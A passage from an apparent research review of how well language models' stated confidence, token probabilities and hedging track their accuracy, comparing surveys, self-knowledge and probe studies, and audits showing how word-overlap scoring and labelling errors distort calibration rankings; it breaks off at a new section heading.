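Bunching is most extreme in the small models. They answered 59% to 76% of the trivia questions correctly, but on average they gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95% or more. Cacioli had predicted that they would do so for more than 60%. Two of the seven models never stated a confidence below 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones modestly better than chance, but this depended on the few answers below the ceiling.

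Averaged over all seven models, stated confidence had a correlation of 0.50 with how easy a question was, so the models did respond to difficulty to some extent. Cacioli therefore concludes only that a minimal prompt fails to elicit the information the models may have about their own errors. Offering ten verbal categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", did not help. Accuracy fell below 5% in five models, probably because the prompt included an instruction to classify confidence in "the answer above" but no instruction to give an answer.

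In Tao and colleagues' Qwen3 series, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.66 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.23 at 32 billion. As in Shen's series, this seems to be because accuracy rose (from 25% to 70%) while mean confidence stayed near 90%. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved from 0.53 to 0.71 at 8 billion parameters and then levelled off. The survey's finding that larger models give more reliable confidence therefore holds for discrimination only up to about 8 billion parameters in this series.

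Across all their question sets, Michael and colleagues found that the models' confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%. Models were overconfident on questions that were hard for them and underconfident on those that were easy, as expected if confidence barely changes with difficulty. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o answered 36% correctly and stated 86% confidence, while o3, a reasoning model from the same company, answered 97% correctly and stated 82%. Seven of the eleven models scored between 29% and 45% on these puzzles, and each was overconfident by at least 26 percentage points.

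The researchers describe their comparison of easy and hard sets as post hoc, so preregistration does not strengthen this result. They also kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which reduced the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The responses they discarded included 54 in which a model had written something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". Removing these could make models look more confident than they are, although 54 is few for a study of this size.

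Reasoning models were better calibrated on life expectancy, with a mean ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for chat models, although both groups were about 53% to 54% accurate. They also rounded less, stating confidence in multiples of five 61% of the time, compared with 91% for chat models. Memorisation may account for part of the advantage. According to another model's check of the written reasoning, about 71% of responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly used the official life-table figures, while none from GPT-4o did. However, Claude Sonnet 3.7's responses almost never did, and it still had an ECE of 0.04.

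The newest models in these surveys can be underconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. On the supposedly unknowable questions, strong models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly, but were right considerably more often.

### Accuracy and the quality of confidence

Tao and colleagues conclude that high accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence. Their main example, Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode, is weaker than it appears. Its accuracy is 67% in the text, which would make it a mediocre model with excellent calibration, but 88% in the full results, among the highest in the survey. Across all 80 models, expected calibration error (ECE) falls steeply as accuracy rises.

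Models with nearly equal accuracy provide better evidence. The table below lists one such model from each of six developers, with the ECE and AUROC of its stated confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.790 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 78.4% | 0.112 | 0.757 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.721 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.131 | 0.727 |
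| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.748 |

Accuracy varies by less than two points, but the highest ECE is more than twice the lowest. Something other than accuracy must affect ECE, although the survey cannot show whether it is the training, the model's response to this prompt or something else. Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of its scored questions correctly, the highest share of any model, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.58.

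ffrench-Constant and colleagues also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but here the lead is tiny. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had a Brier score of 0.103, and only the unrounded figures put Claude first. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

The more striking result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25%. However, this baseline is misleading. A model that is right with frequency a, and always states exactly a, has a Brier score of

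a(1 − a)

which is 0.1875 at 25% accuracy but 0.25 at 50%. An honest model that gets half the questions right would therefore score worse than the guesser. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would have had by always stating its own average accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
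| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five rows show the models that scored worse than the guesser. Of these, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did clearly worse than its own constant forecast. Two did slightly better, and two did about the same. Among the joint leaders, Claude Opus 4.6 improved on its constant forecast by about twice as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

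Company policy also affected these scores. OpenAI's models and Gemini 2.5 often refused to quote a word from a copyrighted book, and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A refusal therefore hurt a model's score much less than a confident wrong answer did. GPT-5 Nano declined 18.7% of the questions, so this rule may partly explain its fairly good score of 0.133.

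Discrimination can also improve without better self-assessment. Cacioli followed the questions that an older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B. The newer model corrected 83% of the older model's confident errors but was hardly less confident about the rest, and its stated confidence averaged 91% on questions it newly got wrong. AUROC rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Opus 4.5, which corrected only 35% of the confident errors but lowered its mean confidence on the others from 89% to 81%. A deployer who wants warnings about the remaining errors would benefit more from the kind of improvement seen in Opus 4.5.

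### The ranking of signals

In Tao and colleagues' survey, hedging words did better than stated numbers and token probabilities by roughly 10% on both ECE and AUROC, averaged over all models. The AUROC advantage comes mainly from the weaker models. Six models that were right less than 30% of the time had a mean AUROC of 0.75 for hedging words and 0.51 for stated numbers. Nine models that were right at least 80% of the time had a mean of 0.74 for both.

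The researchers themselves explain why small models did well. These models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the judge tended to score such responses as highly uncertain. Many of them were also wrong, so the scores separated right from wrong answers well even though the models had expressed no doubt. The judge was in effect detecting sloppy responses, which could still be useful for filtering a weak model's output but is weak evidence that the model knows when it is wrong. The only test of the judge itself used short made-up sentences such as "Laura believes it is highly likely that...", and the judge ranked the hedging words in them sensibly.

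Another difficulty is that the researchers dropped 17% of responses on average, and up to 5,000 for Qwen3-0.6B, because they could not extract an answer or a confidence. To check whether this mattered, they scored random subsets of GPT-4.1 mini's responses, and half the questions gave nearly the same results as the full set. But failures are not random. Reasoning models, for example, often reached the length limit before answering, which is more likely on hard questions. Dropping those cases would make such models look more accurate and perhaps better calibrated.

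Adding a signal based on sampling changes the ranking again. In a supplementary test on Qwen3, the researchers drew ten more answers per question and measured how often these contradicted the original answer. At 32 billion parameters, this signal had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.71 for hedging and 0.69 for stated numbers. At 0.6 billion, hedging had the highest AUROC at 0.76, compared with 0.63 for sampling.

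Studies can disagree about whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated, even for the same model. Michael and colleagues found stated confidence slightly better calibrated in most comparisons for GPT-4o and two Llama models. For the same version of GPT-4o, or one close to it, Tao and colleagues found a lower ECE for token probability (0.13) than for stated confidence (0.21). Michael and colleagues measured token probability over the answer alone, while Tao and colleagues measured it over the whole response. The same difference complicates the comparison of results on post-training.

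### The ranking of subjects and families

Tao and colleagues report that AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, biology, health and physics than in law, philosophy, history and psychology. Cacioli found nearly the opposite. Confidence best separated correct from incorrect answers in applied and professional subjects, including law, medicine and accounting (mean AUROC 0.75), and did so worst in formal reasoning (0.66) and natural science (0.66). The professional subjects ranked first in all 500 resamplings of the questions. Accuracy was also lowest in these subjects, so easier questions cannot explain their higher AUROC.

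The two surveys may disagree because only Tao and colleagues asked for a written analysis. Writing out the steps of a calculation may reveal an error, whereas working through a point of law may not reveal a gap in memory. But the surveys also used different questions and grouped subjects differently, and neither tried both prompts.

Results for the models in both surveys suggest that these differences in procedure matter a good deal. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 for Gemma 3 27B in the survey with written analysis and 0.57 in the atlas. The figures were 0.72 and 0.62 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 0.68 and 0.51 for Gemma 3 12B. The atlas figure alone would suggest that Gemma 3 12B's stated confidence is hardly better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons whether or not it is prompted to, scored 0.78 and 0.77.

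Whether a model responds with a number or a yes or no can matter as much. Twenty of the atlas models had also taken a test in which they decided after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Across these models, discrimination on that test had a rank correlation of 0.00 with discrimination in the atlas. Three Gemma 3 models passed Cacioli's screening on the keep-or-withdraw test but were close to chance when they stated a percentage.

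Family averages are a poor guide to individual models. Anthropic's eight models had the highest mean AUROC in the atlas (0.78) and Google's five Gemma models the lowest (0.57), but individual Gemma models ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 and OpenAI's from 0.58 to 0.80. A model's ranking can also differ between surveys. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in both the atlas and ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-worst Brier score in that test, but its AUROC in the atlas was slightly higher than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the test's joint leaders. These results can both be right because the Brier score and AUROC measure different things.

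Rankings also changed between question sets within a single study. In Michael and colleagues' results, o3 had the lowest ECE of all eleven models on trivia (0.04) and on judging ready-made answers (0.02), but the highest on school science (0.15), where it was underconfident. Claude Sonnet 4 had an ECE of 0.45 on the ready-made answers, compared with 0.08 for its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

A model's profile across subjects is even less reliable. When Cacioli split each model's questions into two random halves, the typical correlation between its two subject profiles was only 0.16. AUROC compares a model's wrong answers with its right ones, and accurate models give few wrong answers. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's chance-level score of 0.49 in natural science is based on seven wrong answers.

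One apparent finding about a model family was an artifact of the software that extracted confidences from the responses. The first version of the atlas gave GPT-oss-120B an AUROC of 0.53 and presented this as a distinctive failure. The software had failed to find a confidence in 980 of the model's 1,500 responses and had recorded 50% for each. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC was 0.80. Cacioli withdrew the claim, along with an inference that training recipe mattered more than size.

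### Why 80 models are not 80 independent cases

Many of these models are related, so overconfidence across them is weaker evidence that another model will be overconfident than it would be if they were unrelated. In Tao and colleagues' survey, 33 of the 80 entries are versions of Qwen. Seven of those are compressed copies of other entries, and eight also appear with their reasoning mode switched off. Three of the seven small models in Cacioli's test are 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one of them retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

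Models without an obvious relationship also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. Agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models agreed more, even after accounting for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

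Shared errors matter for calibration if the models are also confident about them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) offers a little evidence that they are. On 46 difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answer, and each model gave that answer consistently when sampled repeatedly. There were only 12 such cases in the main comparison, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

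Some of these errors come from the test rather than the models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. All 37 chose the same option on one of these questions, and 36 did on six others. The paper attributes this agreement to flaws in the test. A wrong answer key makes every capable model look confidently mistaken, however many models the survey includes.

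A standard formula shows how quickly such dependence reduces the value of a large survey. If the results of n models have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With 80 models and a correlation of 0.1, that is 9. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 3. These correlations are only illustrations, because Kim and colleagues measured agreement on wrong answers, not the correlation between calibration scores.

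Families also differ in accuracy and in how well they follow a given prompt, which makes them hard to compare. Four of the five Gemma models in the atlas are from the Gemma 3 generation, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, while the Anthropic group consists of much more accurate commercial models. Choosing models of equal accuracy, as in the six-developer table above, still leaves differences in how well they follow the prompt. Grok 3 may be better calibrated than GPT-4.1 in general, or this prompt may suit it better. To find out, researchers would have to test both models with several prompts and on questions that neither has seen.

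## Whether confidence tracks the model or the question

Some questions look hard, such as those that concern obscure people or ask for an exact date. If every model lowers its confidence on such questions, and most models get them wrong more often, confidence will separate right answers from wrong ones across model families. The finding will then seem to transfer because the models are tested on the same questions, not because each model can assess its own knowledge. To tell these explanations apart, researchers can check whether a model's confidence predicts its own errors better than it predicts another model's.

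### Twenty models answering yes or no

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for this kind of self-knowledge in 20 models from seven developers. They used six question sets: SQuAD (general knowledge, without the usual accompanying passages), MMLU-Pro, LegalBench, MATH and Omni-MATH (both mathematics), and SciCode (scientific programming). In the main condition, they asked each model whether it could answer a question it had not yet attempted, and collected one yes-or-no response at temperature zero.

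Yes-or-no judgements are hard to compare across models because some models answer yes more readily than others. Suppose models A and B rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but A answers yes to the easiest 80 and B only to the easiest 20. The ordinary correlation between their judgements is just 0.25, despite the identical rankings. Tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each judgement comes from a hidden, normally distributed score, with a yes whenever the score passes the model's own threshold, and it estimates the correlation between the hidden scores. For A and B the estimate is 1, because whenever they disagree, A answers yes and B answers no.

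On SQuAD, a single factor shared by the models accounted for about 55% of the variation in these hidden scores. The models mostly rated the same questions as hard but used different thresholds. One factor was also dominant on MMLU-Pro and LegalBench, but less clearly. On the mathematics and programming sets, the correlations violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

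Their second measure, pairwise calibration, tests whether differences in confidence between two models match differences in performance. A says yes and B says no to 60 of the 100 questions. If this reflects knowledge of their own abilities, A should be right and B wrong more often on those 60 than on the rest. If A just has a lower threshold for saying yes, that pattern should not appear. The score is a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which is 0 when the two differences are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

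The average τ was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. Even these small values can arise without self-knowledge if one model is better than the other. In the extreme case, model B predicts failure on every question and fails every one. The differences between the models are then just A's own confidence and results, so τ only measures how well A's confidence ranks its own answers. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, τ vanished on every set except MATH.

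The exception seems to come from models solving the problems. Reasoning models often worked through a problem when asked whether they could solve it, then based their yes or no on the attempt. The signal was concentrated in pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. Moran and Whiting don't count answers based on an attempt as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The distinction matters less for deferral, because confidence based on an attempt can still be useful, though it takes nearly as much compute as answering. Solving the problem also doesn't fully explain why τ was not significant between two reasoning models, because a model could have reported that its attempt failed.

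Moran and Whiting then asked whether the shared sense of difficulty matches actual difficulty. They compared each question's position on the main confidence factor with its position on the main performance factor. They repeated this for only the contentious questions, where 10% to 90% of models said yes and 10% to 90% were right.

| Question set | Correlation, all questions | Correlation, contentious questions |
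|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| LegalBench | 0.04 | −0.03 |

They describe this as a collapse, which fits Omni-MATH and MATH better than MMLU-Pro and SciCode, where about half the correlation remained. Removing the easiest and hardest questions also lowers a correlation by itself, because it narrows the range of difficulty. When they asked models that had answered correctly with extra context whether the models could have answered correctly without it, the correlation on MATH hardly changed (0.36 to 0.34). Still, in most cases the models' shared estimates of difficulty were least accurate where the models differed, which is where a user choosing between models would need those estimates.

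### Yes-rates and Brier scores

Moran and Whiting also found the Gemini family consistently the most overconfident, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro shared the best Brier score in ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test. These results can both be right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, stating 90% confidence in each right answer and 55% in each wrong one. Its Brier score is

0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.55² ≈ 0.07

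which is very good. If it must say only yes or no, and says yes whenever its confidence is above 50%, it says yes to all 100 questions and looks overconfident by 20 points. A yes-rate shows where a model sets its threshold, while a Brier score also rewards differences in confidence on either side of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also differ from the rest of its family. On MATH, its yes-or-no judgements were the best of any model's, whether the score penalised false yeses or missed ones more heavily.

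### One model's confidence in another's answers

If confidence mostly reflects the question, one model's confidence should help predict whether another model's answers are correct. In an early example, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) used Llama 2 70B's probability for its own answer to a question as the confidence in GPT-4's answer to the same question. At the time, GPT-4's users could not see its token probabilities. Llama 2's probability predicted whether GPT-4 was correct better than GPT-4's stated confidence did, even though it contained no information about GPT-4.

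In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether each model would answer MMLU questions correctly. Given only the question, the two were about equally good at predicting either model's success. When they were also given the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

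The researchers then trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the past answers of eight models. On MMLU answers from Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight, its predictions had an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.876. A version trained on Phi-3-mini's own past answers did slightly worse, at 0.026 and 0.853. Changing the question set worsened the general predictor's calibration but not its ranking of answers. When it moved from MMLU to TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.896 matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 compared with 0.023. These predictors saw the answers and could check them against their own knowledge, so their success does not come from judging difficulty alone.

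Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, obtained a similar result without training the models. They had 12 models predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, one of which measured accuracy in different MMLU subjects. The table shows how well four kinds of prediction matched a model's actual accuracy across subjects. In the first three, the predicting models saw the test questions.

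| Source of the prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.43 |
| The model, asked about capable AI systems in general | 0.40 |
| Other models, asked about themselves (averaged) | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured accuracy (averaged) | 0.83 |

The last two rows have an advantage because averaging removes some noise. In the first two rows, which are a fairer comparison, asking a model about itself made almost no difference. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation in accuracy across subjects is specific to one model, so there was little self-knowledge to find at the subject level, though there is more room for it at the level of individual questions.

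### Evidence for private self-knowledge

The best-known evidence that models know something private about themselves comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses, such as whether a response would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from the same records. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the second model. If the training records were all that mattered, the two should have done about equally well. But the method failed on properties of long responses and on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

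The advantage has other possible explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that differences in training data may make one model better than another at predicting itself without any introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that a model may have privileged access to its own behaviour, but note that it could get this access by simulating its response rather than monitoring its internal states. Simulation would be enough for calibration if it showed which answers were likely to be wrong.

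Attempts to find the same advantage elsewhere have had mixed results. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that without fine-tuning, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The tasks included predicting a particular word of a response and a choice in an ethical dilemma. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how often a change to the prompt would change an answer. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted themselves better than they predicted each other, but Qwen also predicted Llama 3.1 8B better than Llama predicted itself.

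None of these tasks involves judging whether an answer is right. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) studied correctness using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing text). Each probe read these states at the end of a question, before any answer, and predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly. The study compared probes that read that model's own states with probes that read another model's, using Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

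Over all questions, probes on a model's own states did not consistently outperform other probes. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions, so anything that predicted one model's success also tended to predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On these factual questions, probes on a model's own states did better in every comparison, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other probe and a perfect AUROC. On the mathematics questions, they had no advantage.

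This is probably the strongest evidence against a purely shared signal, but the effect is small. Selecting disagreements also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage, because any information in that model's internal states about its own success now leads to the wrong prediction. Even so, that disadvantage would mean that internal states carry something specific to each model. The result concerns information a trained classifier can extract, which may not appear in the confidence a model expresses.

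Besides differing in threshold, models differ in how well their token probabilities distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.85 for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same TriviaQA questions. In all four, token probability was least informative about science and technology. A model could achieve a higher AUROC by judging the general difficulty of questions more accurately, so a higher AUROC alone does not show private self-knowledge.

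### What one yes or no can miss

Moran and Whiting's method would have trouble detecting an effect as small as the one in the probes, because it records no difference when both models say yes, even if one is 55% confident and the other 99%. A single response at temperature zero also doesn't show how close the model was to giving the opposite answer.

Taking differences makes the noise worse. If a share r of the variation in each model's judgements is signal rather than noise, and the judgements correlate at c, then the share of signal in their difference is

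(r − c) / (1 − c)

assuming that both models' judgements vary equally and their noise is independent. With r = 0.8 and c = 0.7, this is only one third. Subtraction removes the shared sense of difficulty but keeps the noise from both models, so a near-zero τ leaves room for a little private knowledge.

To reduce this problem, Moran and Whiting took one or two models per question set, asked them each question 20 times at temperature 1, and used the share of yeses as confidence. They compared this with the consensus, meaning the share of all tested models that said yes when asked once. The consensus predicted the model's errors better in six of seven cases. In the seventh, GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, the two were almost tied, with an AUROC of 0.632 for the model's own judgements and 0.630 for the consensus. A simple classifier using only features of the question's text, such as its length, reached 0.635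 there. On SQuAD, the same kind of classifier was no better than chance, while GPT-4o's judgements reached 0.731. Models can therefore recognise difficulty that is not visible in the wording, even if different models largely recognise the same difficulty.

Such a shared signal can transfer between families and still be useful for deferral, since it identifies questions that most models get wrong, but it cannot identify the gaps of one particular model. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, exactly one of two models was right on roughly 20% of factual questions. A purely shared signal would rate each of these questions equally hard for both models, so a system that used it to choose between them would do no better there than always picking the model with the better overall record. If a new model had been trained on little text about a field that other models handled well, the signal would rate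 questions in that field as easy, and a system relying on it would accept the new model's wrong answers. Researchers who report a new model's AUROC could check for this by also reporting how well another model's confidence predicts the same errors.

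## Literature reviews and audits of how calibration is scored

A reviewer can combine findings from separate studies only if the studies measured the same thing in the same way. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, surveyed 159 papers on uncertainty in language models and found little such uniformity. Of these papers, 146 tested whether an uncertainty score predicts correct answers, and 81 of the 146 reported only ranking measures such as AUROC. These 81 papers therefore cannot show whether 80% confidence means 80% accuracy on any model. Liang and colleagues also point out that some papers present ranking results as calibration.

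The survey also found that papers often do not say what they count as correct. Some require the exact words of the reference answer and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the resulting scores as if they were equivalent. Many methods that use a model's internal states are both trained and tested on labels that mark answers as correct or incorrect, so labelling errors can affect both the method and its test.

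### What a meta-analysis would need

Liang and colleagues classify methods but do not pool results. A meta-analysis would average the effects found in many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is difficult for calibration because AUROC and ECE measure different properties, and no formula converts one into the other. Even two ECE values may not be comparable if the researchers used different bins.

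The studies also share models and questions, so their results are not independent. For example, three of the audits below tested the same version of Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Anything unusual about that model, such as a tendency to write long answers, will affect all three.

Missing variances are another obstacle. A reviewer can estimate the standard error of an AUROC from the numbers of right and wrong answers, but comparing two methods on the same answers also requires the correlation between their scores, which has to be calculated from answer-by-answer data.

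The most workable approach may be to pool differences between methods tested on the same model and questions. This would remove differences in difficulty, but not labelling errors that favour one method.

### Word overlap as a test of correctness

Many studies score free answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. Precision is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, and an answer counts as right if its F1 passes a threshold such as 0.3.

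*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how this goes wrong. To a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model gave a twelve-word sentence that named the author and ended in "1813". The reference was just "1813", so recall was 1 but precision was 1/12, and the correct answer failed. For a one-word reference and an n-word answer that contains it,

F1 = 2 / (n + 1)

which is below 0.3 whenever the answer has six words or more.

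The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 11,600 questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SQuAD. It labelled the answers first by word overlap and then with a judge model, GPT-4o mini, which compared their meaning with the reference. The prompt asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but Mistral often wrote long ones. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% by word overlap and 39.0% by the judge's labels, compared with 29.0% and 64.8% on TriviaQA. A model with those TriviaQA results and an average confidence of 65% would look well calibrated on average by the judge's labels but 36 points overconfident by word overlap.

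The labels also changed the ranking of methods. The table gives mean AUROC over the three question sets, with no worked examples in the prompt. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. EigenScore and effective rank measure how spread out the model's internal states are.

| Method | Llama: word overlap | Llama: judge | Mistral: word overlap | Mistral: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
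| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length is the best error detector for both models when answers are scored by word overlap, but semantic entropy is best for both when the judge's labels are used instead. The audit therefore weakens the case for several methods but strengthens it for semantic entropy relative to them.

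The paper also concludes that simple measures of length can rival complex methods, but this depends on the prompt. With five worked examples, the best length measure came within about 0.02 of semantic entropy for each model by the judge's labels. Without examples, it was 0.07 to 0.08 behind. Wrong answers tended to be longer by the judge's labels too, so length is partly a real signal of correctness. A method that correlates with length is therefore not necessarily exploiting a flaw in the labels.

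The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop for perplexity, whose AUROC for Mistral on Natural Questions fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage comes from dividing by the lower value, and the drop is 31% of the original value. The paper is inconsistent about this, reporting the same drop in effective rank for Llama as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another. A more informative measure is the drop relative to chance. Since an AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance.

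The human check of the judge is less convincing than the comparison itself. Three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers, and the agreement score was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for word overlap. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose only answers on which the judge and word overlap disagreed, so the sample cannot show how often both are wrong. The reported results also do not fit this description. If the two always disagreed, exactly one of them would identify each positive case and their recalls would sum to 1, but the paper gives a recall of 0.957 for each.

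The treatment of refusals also affects scores. With examples in the prompt, Llama declined to answer 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions, and the study counted every refusal as a hallucination. A model that consistently says it does not know has made no false claim, but under this rule a method that gives that response low uncertainty counts as missing an error.

### When labelling errors change a ranking

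Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when labelling errors are harmless to a ranking and when they are not. Let A be the true AUROC of a method. Let a be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and b the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Suppose that, among answers of the same true correctness, the labelling errors have nothing to do with the method's confidence. The formula that Santilli and colleagues derive then simplifies to

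measured AUROC = ½ + (a + b − 1) · (A − ½)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.85, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the expected ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. The paper calls the measured AUROC unbiased in this case, but only the ranking is unbiased.

Scoring errors that correlate with confidence can change how confidence methods rank. Suppose 100 answers are all correct, half of them short and half long, and a word-overlap metric marks the long ones wrong. The probability of a whole answer also tends to be lower for long answers. If it is lower for every long answer than for every short one, using it as the confidence score gives an AUROC of 1. A method that ignores length would score about 0.5 and look far worse, even though there were no wrong answers for either method to detect.

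Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on four models and four question sets, using seven ways of scoring correctness. Changing only the scoring changed the ranking of the methods. Answer length did well when the scoring relied on word overlap or on similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last when a model trained or prompted as a judge scored the answers. Human raters assessed 450 answers, with four ratings for each, and agreed most with the judge models.

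This is better evidence for using a judge than the check in *The Illusion of Progress*, because the researchers drew the answers at random. However, all the rated answers came from Qwen2.5 7B, and the prompted judge was a larger model from the same family. Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge's errors may correlate with an uncertainty method if the same model is used for both. They also suggest that writing style could affect both a judge's verdict and a model's verbal confidence, but they did not test this.

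### Comparing models with a biased scorer

Even independent labelling errors can distort a comparison between models. The formula preserves the ranking of methods tested on one set of answers because they share the same a and b, but a and b can differ between models. Suppose two models each get 60% of questions right, and each model's confidence has a true AUROC of 0.80. The scorer never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects 26% of the first model's right answers and 53% of the second's. The measured AUROCs will be 0.72 and 0.67, so the first model will appear better at recognising its errors.

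Those rejection rates come from Cacioli, who compared an automatic scorer with 1,200 human judgements while revising *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* The scorer had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because the answers were inside longer sentences. Correcting this raised Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA from 42.7% to 56.0% but lowered the AUROC of its token probability from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first to third of four models.

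If the errors had been independent of confidence, Mistral's AUROC would have been too low. It was too high, so the errors probably correlated with confidence, as in the example of the 100 right answers.

The correction also undid one of the paper's main findings, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. Earlier versions had reported a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and how informative confidence was. With the new labels, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. The new scorer still makes errors. In a further check of seven models, 18% of the answers it rejected were right, and this rate differed between models by a factor of up to 2.4.

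### Rewording the prompt and changing the answer

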